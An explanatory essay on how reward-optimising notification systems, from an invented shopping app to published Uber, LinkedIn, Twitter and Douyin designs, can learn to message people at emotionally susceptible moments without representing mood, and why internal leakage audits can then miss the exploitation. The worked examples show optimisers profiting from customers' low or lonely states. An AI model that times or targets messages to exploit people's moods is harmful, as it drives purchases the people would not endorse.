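# How systems trained on reward can exploit emotional states they never represent

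## Conversion optimisers, moods and audits: the basic ideas

A conversion optimiser is a system that a company trains or tunes to increase the rate of a measurable action, such as a purchase, click or visit. Shops, delivery services and social networks use these systems to decide which messages to send customers and when. A person's readiness to buy depends partly on mood, so a system built only to increase sales may come to exploit moods it has no data on.

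In an invented but ordinary case, a shopping app sends each customer one message a day about current offers and lets a learning system choose when to send it. The system receives the hour, the day of the week, the date of the customer's last purchase and a record of which messages the customer opened. Its reward is 1 if the customer buys something within an hour of the message and 0 otherwise. In the first weeks it sends messages at all hours, but a few months later it sends most of them at around 11 p.m. No engineer chose that hour or gave the system any data on how customers feel. But late in the evening many customers are tired and some are lonely or low, and people in these states may buy things they would have passed over at noon.

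The claim is that a conversion optimiser can learn to reach people when their mood makes them easiest to persuade, because reward is higher at those times, even though nothing inside it represents mood. If so, an auditor who searches the system for information about mood and finds none has not shown that it does not exploit people's moods. The auditor would also need to examine when the messages go out and what effects they have. Both the claim and the conclusion about audits are open to dispute. Customers who respond more at 11 p.m. may simply be free then, and a system whose messages follow mood presumably carries some information about mood, even if only in the hour at which it sends them.

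### Learning from reward

Reward is the number a learning system receives after it acts, here 1 or 0. A policy is the rule that maps what the system observes to an action, such as "send now" or "wait". Training changes the policy so that the average reward rises.

The simplest version of the app's problem is a contextual bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. In each round the system observes a context (the hour, the day, the customer's history), picks an action and receives the reward for that action only. If it sends at 9 a.m., it gets no data on what the same customer would have done at 11 p.m. It therefore has to explore, which means sometimes taking an action that doesn't currently look best to learn what it yields. Without exploration, the app might have settled permanently on 9 a.m. in the first week.

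Many systems keep a running estimate called a Q-value. Q(s, a) is the reward that the system expects if it takes action a in situation s. In a bandit only the immediate reward counts. In full reinforcement learning, where today's message can affect what the customer does next week, later rewards count as well, each reduced by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. A standard method, Q-learning, corrects the estimate after each step:

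Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that follows, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. With γ at zero, the rule estimates only immediate reward, as in the bandit. The formula has no term for why a reward came. Engineers call this kind of learning model-free because the system estimates how much reward an action brings without modelling how the customer's situation changes or why the customer responds. The app can therefore learn a high Q-value for sending at 11 p.m. without representing what people are like at that hour.

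Mood is a hidden state here, meaning that it affects the outcome but the system does not observe it. (Engineers also use "hidden state" for the internal activations of some neural networks, which is a different meaning.) The hour is a proxy for mood because the system observes it and it correlates with mood. If more customers are low at 11 p.m. than at noon, and low customers buy more readily, then sales per message will be higher at 11 p.m., and the system will respond to that difference.

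A policy is state-contingent if its actions vary with people's state, whether or not the system detects that state. The app's policy may well be state-contingent, but it has no mood variable, meaning an input, stored value or internal activation pattern that represents a person's emotional state and that the system uses as such. A company can also profit from moods with a policy that does not vary with them. One example is polling, in which the company sends frequent prompts that cost little to send, at no particular time, and people respond when they happen to be susceptible.

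Researchers usually look for a mood variable in a neural network with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations, which are the layers of numbers it computes between input and output. To build one, a researcher collects activations from many occasions on which the customer's mood is known, perhaps from a short questionnaire answered at the time. The researcher then trains the probe, often just a weighted sum of the activations with a cut-off, to tell low moods from ordinary ones, and tests it on occasions not used in training. If it does clearly better than guessing, the activations contain information about mood. This doesn't show that the network uses that information, because the probe is separate from the network and changes nothing in it. If the probe fails, there can be several causes.

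### Susceptible and convenient moments

*A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) follows a typology by the psychologist Klaus Scherer in which emotions are short, intense responses to something specific, moods are more diffuse and last longer, and attitudes are stable likes and dislikes. Any recommender system uses information about attitudes, since past purchases reflect what someone likes. The worry about timing concerns emotions and moods, which come and go while the person's tastes stay the same. The difference between emotions and moods matters little for the timing of messages, so "mood" can refer to both.

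A susceptible moment is a time when a person's passing emotional state makes them more likely to take an action they would not endorse in their ordinary state. In a comment on the Facebook case discussed below, the charity Money and Mental Health argued that people's defences are down when they feel low, and that purchases made then bring brief relief followed by self-blame. To count as a susceptible moment, the emotional state must make the action more likely, and the action must be one the person would not ordinarily endorse. Someone who buys an umbrella while sad has not had a susceptible moment if they needed it and would have bought it in any mood.

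A moment is convenient when a person has the time and attention to act on a wish they already have. Suppose two of the app's customers buy something at 11 p.m. One has put the children to bed and finally has ten minutes to replace a broken kettle. The other has had a bad day and orders a jacket that she wouldn't have bought that morning and regrets the next day. The system records a 1 for both purchases, although only the first was made at a convenient moment.

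A better measure of sales does not separate the two cases. Careful marketers look at uplift, the probability of a conversion if they send a message minus the probability if they do not:

uplift = P(purchase | message) − P(purchase | no message)

Uplift is a better measure than total sales because it excludes purchases that would have happened anyway. But the message may have caused both the kettle and the jacket purchases, and uplift doesn't distinguish between them. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the reward, such as returns, cancelled orders or the customer's opinion a week later. Even this evidence is rough, because a customer might return the kettle only because it is too large, or keep the jacket despite regretting it.

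### Systems that estimate emotion

Some designers put emotion into the system on purpose. Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, describe a video recommender called ESMR that estimates each user's emotional state every day. While the user seems stable, ESMR recommends the video with the highest predicted chance of being watched. After three or more consecutive days of mainly negative or neutral emotion, it switches to a second policy, which it has trained by Q-learning. The reward for this second policy has three parts:

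R = R_eng + α R_emo + β R_cause

The first part measures engagement, such as watch time. The second is a fixed bonus that the system receives when the user moves from a negative state to a neutral or positive one. The third rewards improvement in those features of behaviour that a separate statistical analysis has picked out as causes of the user's emotions. (The α here is a weight, distinct from the step size in the Q-learning formula.)

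ESMR has a mood variable. The estimated emotion is part of the situation s on which the Q-values depend, and it also determines which policy the system follows. The learning method is still model-free, so a model-free system can include a mood variable. The ordinary engagement model also takes predicted emotion as an input, though it learns only whether people watch or skip. ESMR's purpose is benign, but if a designer kept the emotion estimate and dropped the bonus for recovery, the system could learn what best holds the attention of stressed people.

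The results are weak evidence about real users. Jain and colleagues simulated all 1,000 users and all 1,000 videos. They report that the average number of days in a negative state fell from 5.22 under the engagement model alone to 2.14 under ESMR, while engagement reward fell by 2.25%. In their comparison of reward components, however, the full system averages 14.98 negative days, and removing the engagement component does not change that figure, the recovery time or the engagement score.

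ESMR derives its emotional labels from behaviour, not from self-reports. Jain and colleagues grouped days of simulated activity by scrolling, watching, liking and similar behaviour, then gave each group an emotional name. Much scrolling with little watching became "stressed", and passive use with low engagement became "disappointed". Their classifier recovers these labels with about 98.3% accuracy, largely from the same kind of behavioural data that produced them. An ordinary engagement optimiser receives those data too. If scrolling and watch time do indicate stress, which the simulation cannot establish, they do so even in a system whose designers never labelled it.

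The best-known dispute about emotional targeting by a business began in 2017, when The Australian published *Facebook targets 'insecure' young people*. The article reported on a 23-page internal document that two of Facebook's Australian executives had prepared for a large bank. According to the newspaper, the document described how Facebook could work out from posts, pictures and online activity when young people felt "stressed", "anxious", "useless" or a "failure". It covered 6.4 million people in Australia and New Zealand, including 1.9 million high-school students with an average age of 16. It also described a weekly pattern, with anticipatory emotions more common early in the week and reflective ones at the weekend.

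Facebook first told the newspaper that it had opened an investigation into a failure of process. In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), it then called the article's premise misleading and stated that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, drew on anonymous and aggregated data, and had never been used to target ads. Antonio Garcia-Martinez, who had worked on Facebook's advertising products, replied in *I'm an ex-Facebook exec* (2017) that such targeting was certainly possible, and that the company was lying if it meant to suggest otherwise. His claim is about what Facebook could do, so it does not contradict the company's statement that this particular analysis was never used for advertising.

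The dispute returned in 2025, when Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook (now Meta), alleged that the company had systematically identified emotionally fragile teenagers and sold advertisers access to them. In *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, Wynn-Williams (2025) told the United States Senate that the practice was widespread throughout her years there. She cited a patent application for inferring personality traits, including emotional stability, from users' communications. The application is weak evidence because it does not prove use and concerns lasting traits rather than passing moods. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality", according to India TV's *Meta accused of targeting vulnerable teens with Ads*.

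Internal messages that Senator Charles Grassley quoted in a public letter to Meta (Grassley, 2025) are harder to dismiss. While colleagues were preparing a response to The Australian, Joel Kaplan, then a Facebook vice president, asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it did not target people by insecurity or by how they were feeling. Rob Sherman, then the deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." In a separate exchange, an employee mentioned a "slippery slope" because the company did do some behavioural targeting.

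Grassley reads these messages as a sign that the public statement was misleading, and he may be right. The quoted lines also fit a less sinister explanation, that Facebook sold no tool labelled with emotions but ran advertising systems that learned from behaviour, so nobody could promise that the results did not follow people's feelings.

### Systems that measure only reward

The second account describes the shopping app. Its designers record what people do and let the policy change in response, without estimating emotions or writing rules about them. The news outlet Infobae says similarly that a social media platform can rearrange the screen without identifying anyone's mood with certainty, because it records which content holds attention. The platform counts both angry and enthusiastic replies as interaction.

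Marketers timed advertisements by mood long before they left the timing to software. For *New Beauty Study Reveals Days, Times And Occasions* (2013), the media agency PHD surveyed American women to find out when in the week they felt most vulnerable about their appearance, so that advertisers could time beauty promotions to match. The women felt worst on Mondays and in the mornings. An advertiser could act on this with a calendar and no data about any individual's mood, but the survey and the media plan would record the intention. A conversion optimiser could reach the same Monday-morning schedule by counting sales. There would then be no survey, and staff could truthfully tell an investigator that nobody had planned it.

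Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist, took the idea further in a 2017 talk that The Singju Post transcribed. As a thought experiment, she asked her audience to suppose that an advertising system had picked up that tickets to Las Vegas sell more easily to people with bipolar disorder who are about to enter a manic phase. The company would not know this. The example leaves open what the system has learned. The system might respond only to a pattern of late-night browsing, or it might have formed an internal variable that marks the approach of mania, although nobody labelled one.

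### Why auditors look for traces of mood

Suppose the app's owner once collected mood data, perhaps through a diary feature, and a regulator or the company's own lawyers have told it to stop using them. Engineers delete the mood column and retrain the system. An auditor has good reason to doubt that this is enough, just as a bank that deletes race from its loan model has to worry about postcodes. ESMR's designers derived their emotional labels from scrolling and watch time, and the app still has records of the same kind. If those records reflect mood, a network can recombine them into something close to the deleted column whenever that helps it predict purchases.

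Auditors therefore run a leakage audit, which checks whether information about a removed or forbidden attribute can still be recovered from a model's inputs or activations. To test for mood, the auditor tries to predict it from the remaining input columns and uses a probe on the activations. Facebook wanted to say that it did not target people by how they felt, but Sherman's reply to Kaplan shows that its own privacy officer could not confirm this. A clean leakage audit appeals to companies because it seems to provide that confirmation.

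A behavioural audit checks how a system's actions and their results vary with people's measured states, without examining the system's internals. For the app, the auditor would ask a sample of customers several times a day how they felt, then compare their answers with the messages they received, what they bought and what they later thought of their purchases. Both kinds of audit need mood data, so a company that has deleted its data to comply with the rules will have to collect more, with its customers' consent, before it can carry out either.

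## How reward alone ties messages to mood

The shopping app has no data on how its customers feel. But any average over customers at 11 p.m. is also an average over their moods at that hour, and this is enough to tie the app's messages to mood.

### The derivation

Let x stand for the context that the system observes, a for its action, m for the customer's mood and r for the reward. Let r(m, a) be the average reward from taking action a with a customer in mood m. Then:

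E[r | x, a] = Σₘ P(m | x) r(m, a)

The left side is the average reward for an action in a given context, such as the share of customers who buy after a message at 11 p.m. The right side breaks that average down by mood. It multiplies the reward in each mood by the share of customers in that mood in that context, then adds the results.

The equation assumes that the context affects reward only through mood, so that a lonely customer responds to a message the same way at 11 p.m. as at 10 a.m. It also assumes that the company chose its actions without knowing more about mood than x reveals, for example by sending at random. If staff had written mainly to customers who had just complained of a bad day, purchases after a message would reflect that choice of customers as well as the message's effect. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call this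 the difference between "seeing" and "doing", or between what we can infer about an outcome from observing an action and what would happen if someone intervened.

*Contextual Bandits with Latent Confounders* (2016) describes the same structure. The learner observes only a context that depends on a hidden one, and the reward depends on the hidden context and the chosen action.

The app can estimate the left side of the equation by counting purchases, but it cannot separate the two factors on the right. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) makes the same point about decision problems with hidden states. A learner that has only observations can estimate the value of each action given what it observes, but not how likely each hidden state is. *Latent Order Bandits* (Carlsson, Mwai and Johansson, 2026) describes a family of algorithms, called latent bandits, that do infer a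 hidden state, but most of them need an accurate model of each state's rewards in advance. An ordinary contextual bandit has no such model.

The system can still choose well without a representation of mood. Since r(m, a) is the same in every context, the value of sending a message can differ between contexts only because the mix of moods differs. The system sends messages where that value is high, so its best action depends on P(m | x), the probability of each mood in a given context, which it never estimates.

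Ignoring a hidden state can cause trouble when actions have long-run effects. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that when observations are treated as the true states, Q-learning handles small departures from that assumption but can oscillate in some simple environments. The app's basic problem doesn't have this difficulty because it involves only one message and one immediate reward.

### A worked example with two sending times

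Suppose the app can message customers at 10 a.m. or 11 p.m., and each customer is always in one of two states, susceptible or ordinary. After a message, 12% of susceptible customers and 3% of ordinary customers buy something. Without a message, 2% buy in either state. The share of customers who are susceptible is 10% at 10 a.m. and 40% at 11 p.m. These numbers are invented for illustration.

Purchases after a message come to:

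11 p.m.: 0.40 × 12% + 0.60 × 3% = 6.6%

10 a.m.: 0.10 × 12% + 0.90 × 3% = 3.9%

Subtracting the 2% who would have bought anyway leaves an uplift of 4.6 percentage points at 11 p.m. and 1.9 at 10 a.m. People who get too many messages turn notifications off, so suppose the company sends messages only when the uplift exceeds 3 points. The app then sends them at 11 p.m. but not at 10 a.m.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule of this kind at LinkedIn, where the system sent a notification if the increase in visits it would cause, divided by the probability of a visit without it, exceeded a threshold. Dividing this way would not change how the app's two hours rank, because the rate without a message is 2% at both.

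The example also shows how closely a rule about sales can match a rule about mood. A message raises the purchase rate by 10 points for susceptible customers and by 1 point for ordinary ones. If p is the share of susceptible customers in a context, the uplift is 1 + 9p points, which exceeds 3 points when p is above about 22%. The company wrote only the rule "send if the uplift exceeds 3 points", but that rule produces exactly the same messages as "send if more than about 22% of customers in this context are susceptible".

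For every 1,000 messages sent at 11 p.m., the app gains 46 purchases, 40 of them from susceptible customers. These customers account for about 87% of the added purchases but received only 40% of the messages. A message raises even an ordinary customer's chance of buying by 1 percentage point, so messages to the same 400 people in their ordinary state would have added 4 purchases. The other 36, or 78% of the added purchases, happened only because the customers were susceptible.

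### When the result holds

Three conditions have to hold: mood changes the uplift, the context correlates with mood, and the data include messages from different times of day.

Mood can change how much people buy without changing how much a message adds. Suppose susceptible customers buy at a rate of 12% with a message and 11% without one, while the others stay at 3% and 2%. The uplift is then 1 percentage point for everyone at both hours, so a system that estimates uplift has no reason to prefer the evening. A system that counts only purchases after a message still records a rate of 6.6% at 11 p.m. and 3.9% at 10 a.m. It moves its messages to the evening, where they bring in no more extra sales than they would in the morning. Uber (2022) describes a production model that scores send times by the predicted probability of an order within 24 hours, without subtracting the orders that would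 have come anyway. Such a model can follow mood even when mood doesn't change the effect of a message.

The system sends at one hour rather than the other because context correlates with mood. If 25% of customers were susceptible at both times, the uplift would be 3.25 points at both, and the app would send at both or at neither. People's moods would still affect what they bought, but not when the app messaged them.

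The system also needs data from both hours, which is why it has to explore. How much exploration is enough depends on the size of the difference. The standard formula for comparing two proportions p₁ and p₂ gives the number of messages needed per slot:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of finding a real one. With 6.6% and 3.9%, n is about 1,070. This assumes that the purchase rate without a message is the same at both hours. If the company has to estimate that too, it needs about 1,490 occasions in each of four groups, with and without a message at each hour. A learning system adjusts gradually instead of waiting for a significance test, but these figures indicate roughly how much data it needs. An app with 100,000 customers could collect this much in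 a day.

*To Prompt or Not to Prompt?* (Bidargaddi, Almirall and colleagues, 2018) analysed data of this kind from a real trial, in which 1,255 people used a workplace well-being app over 89 days. The app picked one of six times of day and then sent a health message with probability one half. The outcome was whether the user recorded their behaviour and feelings in the app within the next 24 hours. The effect was largest at 12:30 p.m., when a message made users 8.8% more likely to do so, with a 90% confidence interval from 4% to 15%. The comparison between hours was exploratory, and the researchers did not test it for significance. Users rated how they felt, but the dataset left out everything they entered, so the researchers estimated the effect of a message at each hour without information about anyone's mood, as the shopping app would.

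### Three ways for messages to meet moods

The most direct route is through context that serves as a proxy for mood. The app first sends messages at varied times and logs the results. It then estimates, for each context, how many customers buy with and without a message, and sends one when the difference for the current context is above the threshold. With only the hour as context, this gives the 11 p.m. policy.

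More detailed context makes the proxy more accurate. Suppose a quarter of customers at 11 p.m. have opened the app several times in the last few minutes, and that 70% of these restless customers are susceptible, against 30% of the rest, so the overall share is still 40%. The uplift is 7.3 points for the restless group and 3.7 for the others. If the company raises its threshold to 5 points, the app will message only the restless group, and about 96% of the added purchases will come from susceptible moments. The only input the engineers added is a count of how often people open the app. Recent activity is a normal input in practice. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a notification system at the video platform Douyin that uses it along with the current time.

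A second route needs no information about the present moment. The system uses a customer's past responses to find the hour that has worked best and sends at that hour every day. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) recommends contextual bandits for learning each user's delivery window. The Douyin system that Zhang and colleagues replaced set each user's times before the day began.

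A nurse who works nights comes home exhausted in the morning. For her the shares are reversed, with a 40% chance of being susceptible at 10 a.m. and 10% at 11 p.m., so 10 a.m. is the best hour to message her. The app will write to her then whether her shift was terrible or good, and on 60% of mornings it will reach her in her ordinary state. About 87% of the purchases it adds will still come from the mornings when she is susceptible, as in the evening example. A rule against using real-time data would change nothing, because the schedule already reflects how her moods vary over the day.

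Learning such an hour from one person's data alone would be slow. At one message a day, collecting 1,070 messages in each of two slots would take almost six years. Systems therefore also use data from other people. Carlsson and colleagues warn that treating each user as a separate problem can lead to poor recommendations. They describe how contextual bandits share one reward function across users, while other methods group users into clusters. The app might assign the nurse a morning slot because customers with similar purchase histories responded well in the morning, without needing any record that she or they work nights.

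The remaining route is polling, in which the app sends everyone one message in each slot, whatever their state. Over the two slots, 25% of its messages reach susceptible people, the same as the share of all moments that are susceptible. But those people respond far more often. Per 1,000 customers, the evening message adds 46 purchases and the morning message 19, for a total of 65. About 77% of these, 40 in the evening and 10 in the morning, come from people who are susceptible at the time, even though the app did not select them.

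The table compares these policies with a hypothetical one that detects mood perfectly and writes only to susceptible customers. The figures are daily totals per 1,000 customers, calculated on the assumption that a second message in a day works as well as the first.

| Policy | Messages | Added purchases | Of which at susceptible moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. only | 1,000 | 19 | 10 (53%) |
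| 11 p.m. only | 1,000 | 46 | 40 (87%) |
| Both slots (polling) | 2,000 | 65 | 50 (77%) |
| Perfect mood detection | 500 | 50 | 50 (100%) |

Under polling, a smaller share of purchases happen at susceptible moments than under the 11 p.m. policy, but the number of such purchases is larger. Polling reaches every susceptible moment that a perfect mood detector would reach. The detector would let the company send fewer messages and annoy fewer people who were never likely to respond. When messages cost almost nothing, a company gains little from detecting mood. The send rule has the same result, because the app sends in both slots once the threshold drops below 1.9 points.

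The risk of annoying users limits how many notifications an app sends. Yuan and colleagues expect that sending one whenever the uplift is positive would almost certainly irritate users and reduce engagement in the long run. Even so, Bidargaddi and colleagues cite an estimate that a smartphone user gets about 50 notifications a day across all apps, and the Douyin data include people who get more than 30 a day from that service alone. Even if every app sent notifications only during a single well-chosen hour, someone with dozens of apps would get them from some app at most hours of the day. The apps together would be polling that person, even if no company had a policy of doing so.

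### How deployment narrows the data

Once the app sends messages only at 11 p.m., this choice limits what it can learn next. *Representation Curriculum* (2026) describes this cycle in ranking systems, where the deployed policy shapes which interactions take place, the platform logs them, and the next policy is trained on the log. The app's new log will contain thousands of messages sent at 11 p.m. and none sent at 10 a.m. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) points out that such a log has no information about the reward from actions the old policy never chose.

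Some methods for learning from logs do worse than leave a gap. A common one, inverse propensity scoring, estimates how a new policy π would have performed by reweighting the rewards that the old policy π₀ collected:

estimated reward of π = (1/n) Σᵢ [ π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ) ] rᵢ

The formula gives each logged reward more weight if the new policy would take that action more often than the old one did. The estimate is sound only if the old policy gave some probability to every action that the new one might take. Suppose the engineers use this formula to compare sending and not sending at 10 a.m. The log for that hour contains only customers who received nothing, 2% of whom bought something, so the estimate for not sending is 2%. A policy that always sends at 10 a.m. would never have taken the logged action, so every record gets a weight of zero and the estimate for sending is 0%, although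 the true figure is 3.9%. The comparison therefore wrongly favors not sending, because the log has no records of messages sent at that hour.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) calls such gaps "blind spots" and proves that, even with unlimited data, a system trained in this way can keep to exactly the actions the old policy took if the pattern of rewards is unfavourable.

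This loop preserves whatever the early data favoured, but does not by itself make a policy more exploitative. If the app had sent only 100 messages in each slot before settling on an hour, 10 a.m. would have come out ahead by chance about one time in six. The app might then have kept sending messages in the morning, when fewer customers were susceptible. More often it would have settled on 11 p.m. After that, the log would no longer have included other hours for comparison, so someone who examined only recent data could not have told that the hour mattered.

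The usual remedy is to keep exploring. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), a theoretical study of how recommenders can drive users' interests to extremes, lists continuous random exploration among the best remedies it found. Yuan and colleagues collected their training data with an ε-greedy policy, which picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise follows the existing rule. If the app used this policy with ε at 10%, it would send at 10 a.m. on 5% of occasions. It would need about 21,400 occasions to collect 1,070 morning messages, which a large company could easily manage.

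Exploration keeps the system's estimates accurate, including those of when people are easiest to persuade. Suppose a wave of layoffs left many customers feeling low in the mornings. An app that still sent a few messages at 10 a.m. would record a rise in sales per message at that hour and start sending more then, while an app that had stopped exploring would have no data on the change.

### What the derivation leaves open

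The hidden state m does not have to be a mood. Suppose the two states are "free" and "busy", with 40% of customers free at 11 p.m. and 10% free at 10 a.m., and 12% of free customers buy after a message. Every number in the log stays the same, and so does the policy that the app learns, but the added purchases now come from people who finally had time to buy something they needed, such as a new kettle. The derivation shows that a conversion optimiser will follow any hidden state that raises the uplift and varies with the context, whether or not that state is a bad mood.

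Bidargaddi and colleagues attribute their results to free time, since their users were mostly office workers and the weekday peak at 12:30 p.m. fell in the lunch break. They also note that random assignment balances factors such as mood between users who got a message and users who did not. This holds within a single hour, so the trial can show that a message at 12:30 p.m. has an effect. But random assignment does not balance mood between 8:30 a.m. and 12:30 p.m., so the trial cannot show why one hour works better than another.

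Even designers who time a message to people's weaknesses may also have convenience in mind. The makers of Drink Less, a British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol, moved its daily reminder from 11 a.m. to 8 p.m. for a trial. According to *Engagement With a Behavior Change App for Alcohol Reduction*, they chose the evening because users might be more vulnerable to heavy drinking then and because it was a convenient time to open the app. Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023) ran the trial and reported in *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* that a reminder at 8 p.m. made users 3.5 times as likely to open the app within the hour, a result that fits either reason equally well.

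In practice the two states probably occur together. If half of the responsive customers at 11 p.m. are low and the other half merely free, the share of added purchases made in susceptible moments falls from 87% to about 43%. The 87% figure therefore holds only if everyone who responds strongly is susceptible, which the sales data cannot confirm.

Even if mood were the only cause, the data would not be enough to determine how many customers were susceptible or how strongly mood affected them. Suppose 20% of customers were susceptible at 11 p.m. and 5% at 10 a.m., and 21% of susceptible customers bought after a message. The purchase rates would again be 6.6% and 3.9%, and the app would learn the same policy, but half as many customers would be susceptible and each would be much more likely to buy after a message.

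## How notification systems choose when to send

Large companies run more complex systems than the shopping app, because they must choose among many possible messages for each person as well as when to send them. Engineers at Uber, LinkedIn, Twitter and Douyin have published accounts of how their systems choose when to send. None of these accounts lists mood as an input, though several list only some of the inputs. All of them describe inputs that could act as proxies for mood, so each system could reach people at susceptible moments by at least one of the same routes as the app.

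### Uber Eats

By the end of 2020, Uber's food-delivery service was sending billions of notifications a month, and customers sometimes got conflicting ones within minutes of each other. Uber then built a system that holds each customer's pending messages in an inbox and schedules when to send them.

The system first scores every possible pairing of a message and a time by the predicted probability that the customer will order within 24 hours. This prediction comes from a boosted-tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. The model's inputs are the hour and day of the week, the type and content of the message, and the customer's past orders and responses to notifications, broken down by weekday and mealtime.

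A linear program then picks the schedule with the highest total score:

maximise Σ sᵢₜ xᵢₜ

Here sᵢₜ is the score for sending message i at time t, and xᵢₜ is 1 if the system sends it then and 0 otherwise. The schedule must follow limits that staff set, such as at most two messages a day, at least eight hours between messages, and restaurant opening hours. If one message is likely to do well at lunch or dinner and another only at lunch, the program sends the second at lunch and the first at dinner. Uber reports that early experiments reduced opt-outs and made notifications more relevant, but gives no figures.

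The weekday and mealtime histories let this system learn a personal schedule without any data on mood. If a customer often orders after a notification on Sunday evening, the score for Sunday evening goes up, whether she is hungry, has time to choose a meal or is dreading Monday. The clock is the system's only information about the present moment, so it cannot respond to an unusually bad Tuesday, although Uber planned to add near-real-time data. Uber's notifications advertise alcohol as well as meals, and someone who orders alcohol on a bad evening may regret it the next day.

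Uber's score includes orders that customers would have placed anyway. These orders hardly favour one hour over another, because every 24-hour window contains each hour of the day once, but they do raise the score of messages sent on days when people order more. The long window also makes the record less precise, because the model credits a notification sent at noon with an order placed at 11 p.m.

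### LinkedIn's move from uplift to long-term visits

The LinkedIn system that Yuan and colleagues describe handles notifications that can wait, such as news of a colleague's work anniversary. Every few hours it takes the top notification in a person's queue and decides whether to send it.

The older version used a survival model, a statistical model of how long it takes for an event to happen, in this case the person's next visit. From this model the system calculated the probability of a visit within a time T, with and without a notification. It sent the notification if:

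[ P(visit | send) − P(visit | not send) ] / P(visit | not send) > τ

The numerator is the uplift, and dividing it by the probability of an unprompted visit adjusts for how active the person is. Suppose a notification would raise one person's chance of visiting from 2% to 3% and another's from 40% to 50%. The relative uplift is 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. With τ at 0.4, the system would message only the first person, although messaging the second would produce ten times as many extra visits on average. The rule therefore favours people and moments for which an unprompted visit to LinkedIn is unlikely.

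Engineers had to tune the threshold τ with A/B tests, which compared different versions on randomly chosen users. Each round took one to three weeks. The threshold also accounted for the long run only crudely, since raising τ just held back more messages in case a better moment came later.

Yuan and colleagues replaced this rule with a double deep Q-network. A neural network takes in the current situation and estimates two Q-values, one for sending and one for not sending, and the system takes the action with the higher value. The reward is a visit before the next decision, and the network learns to predict the discounted sum of all later rewards. Its training target is:

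y = r + γ Q⁻( s′, argmax Q(s′, a′) )

This differs from ordinary Q-learning only in that the current network, Q, picks the best next action while a second network, Q⁻, estimates that action's value. Ordinary Q-learning uses one set of estimates for both steps, so it tends to pick actions whose values it has overestimated.

The most important inputs were the number on the app's badge (the red counter of unseen notifications), the time of the person's last visit, the number of notifications they had received in the past week and details from their profile. Mood is not among them, but the time of the last visit reflects the person's current behavior, like the shopping app's count of how often a customer has opened it in the last few minutes. If people check LinkedIn repeatedly when they are restless, and respond to notifications more readily then, the network can learn to message them at those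 times.

The same team extended the approach to notifications that cannot wait. Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward with three parts:

r = w₁ × visits + w₂ × clicks − w₃ × messages sent

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ express how much the company values each item. For clicks, the engineers used an existing model's prediction instead of the observed result because the prediction was less noisy. The listed inputs again include recent notifications, profile details and the user's context, but not mood.

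This work also shows that a long-term reward is not enough if the system estimates it badly. The plain double Q-network sent 7.72% more notifications than the existing system, and weekly active users fell by 0.69%. Prabhakar and colleagues then added conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the training data. The new version sent fewer notifications than the existing system and brought more visits, and LinkedIn deployed it to all users.

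### Twitter's model of streaks

Neither LinkedIn network contains an explicit model of how people change in response to notifications. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) built one for Twitter in *Should I send this notification?*, which makes their method model-based. Their model uses a streak, the number of notifications in a row that a person has just opened or ignored. Three opens in a row give a streak of 3, and ignoring the next notification resets it to −1.

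An existing model estimated the probability p̂ that a given person would open a given notification. O'Brien and colleagues adjusted this for the streak:

P(open) = min( f(c, s) × p̂, 1 )

Here, s is the streak, c is one of six user types, and f is a factor that the engineers measured from past data. People were more likely than usual to open the next notification after a run of opens, and less likely after a run of ignored ones. The engineers used this model to calculate, for each user type and streak, the lowest p̂ at which sending would increase the discounted number of future opens. The live system only had to look up this threshold in a table.

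The streak could predict opens without causing them. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of someone who opens everything on weekends and ignores everything on weekdays. This person's streak is high on Sunday, but only because it is the weekend. The engineers therefore assumed that only a fraction κ of the correlation was causal and tried several values of κ.

In this example, the streak is a proxy for a hidden state, the weekend, which is harmless. But a week of lonely evenings spent on the phone would also produce a streak. The system would then estimate a higher chance of another open, even though its streak model has no input for loneliness or the hour. O'Brien and colleagues mention time of day only as a signal they might add later.

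### Systems that use longer histories

LinkedIn has since moved to a different kind of model. Ocejo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers*, describe a decision transformer, a relative of the networks behind language models. It reads a sequence of past situations, actions and rewards, and predicts the next action. Each logged action comes with the return that followed it:

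Rₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + … + γᴴ rₜ₊ᴴ

H is the number of later steps that the engineers count. In training, the network learns which actions went with which returns. When it runs, it predicts the range of realistic returns for this person, then picks the action that goes with a return at around the 70th percentile. It can send a push notification, change the app's badge or do nothing. The rewards are predicted clicks and actual visits, with a penalty for notification volume.

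The inputs Ocejo and colleagues list include the time since the last visit, past visit rates, recent notifications and the content of the candidate message. They report no input for mood, but their new model uses more than ten times as many features as the old one and draws on data from the last four decision points instead of one. In the shopping app, a single extra input raised the share of added purchases made at susceptible moments from 87% to 96%. A longer, more detailed record gives a network more chances to learn a proxy for mood, although Ocejo and colleagues don't examine whether theirs did.

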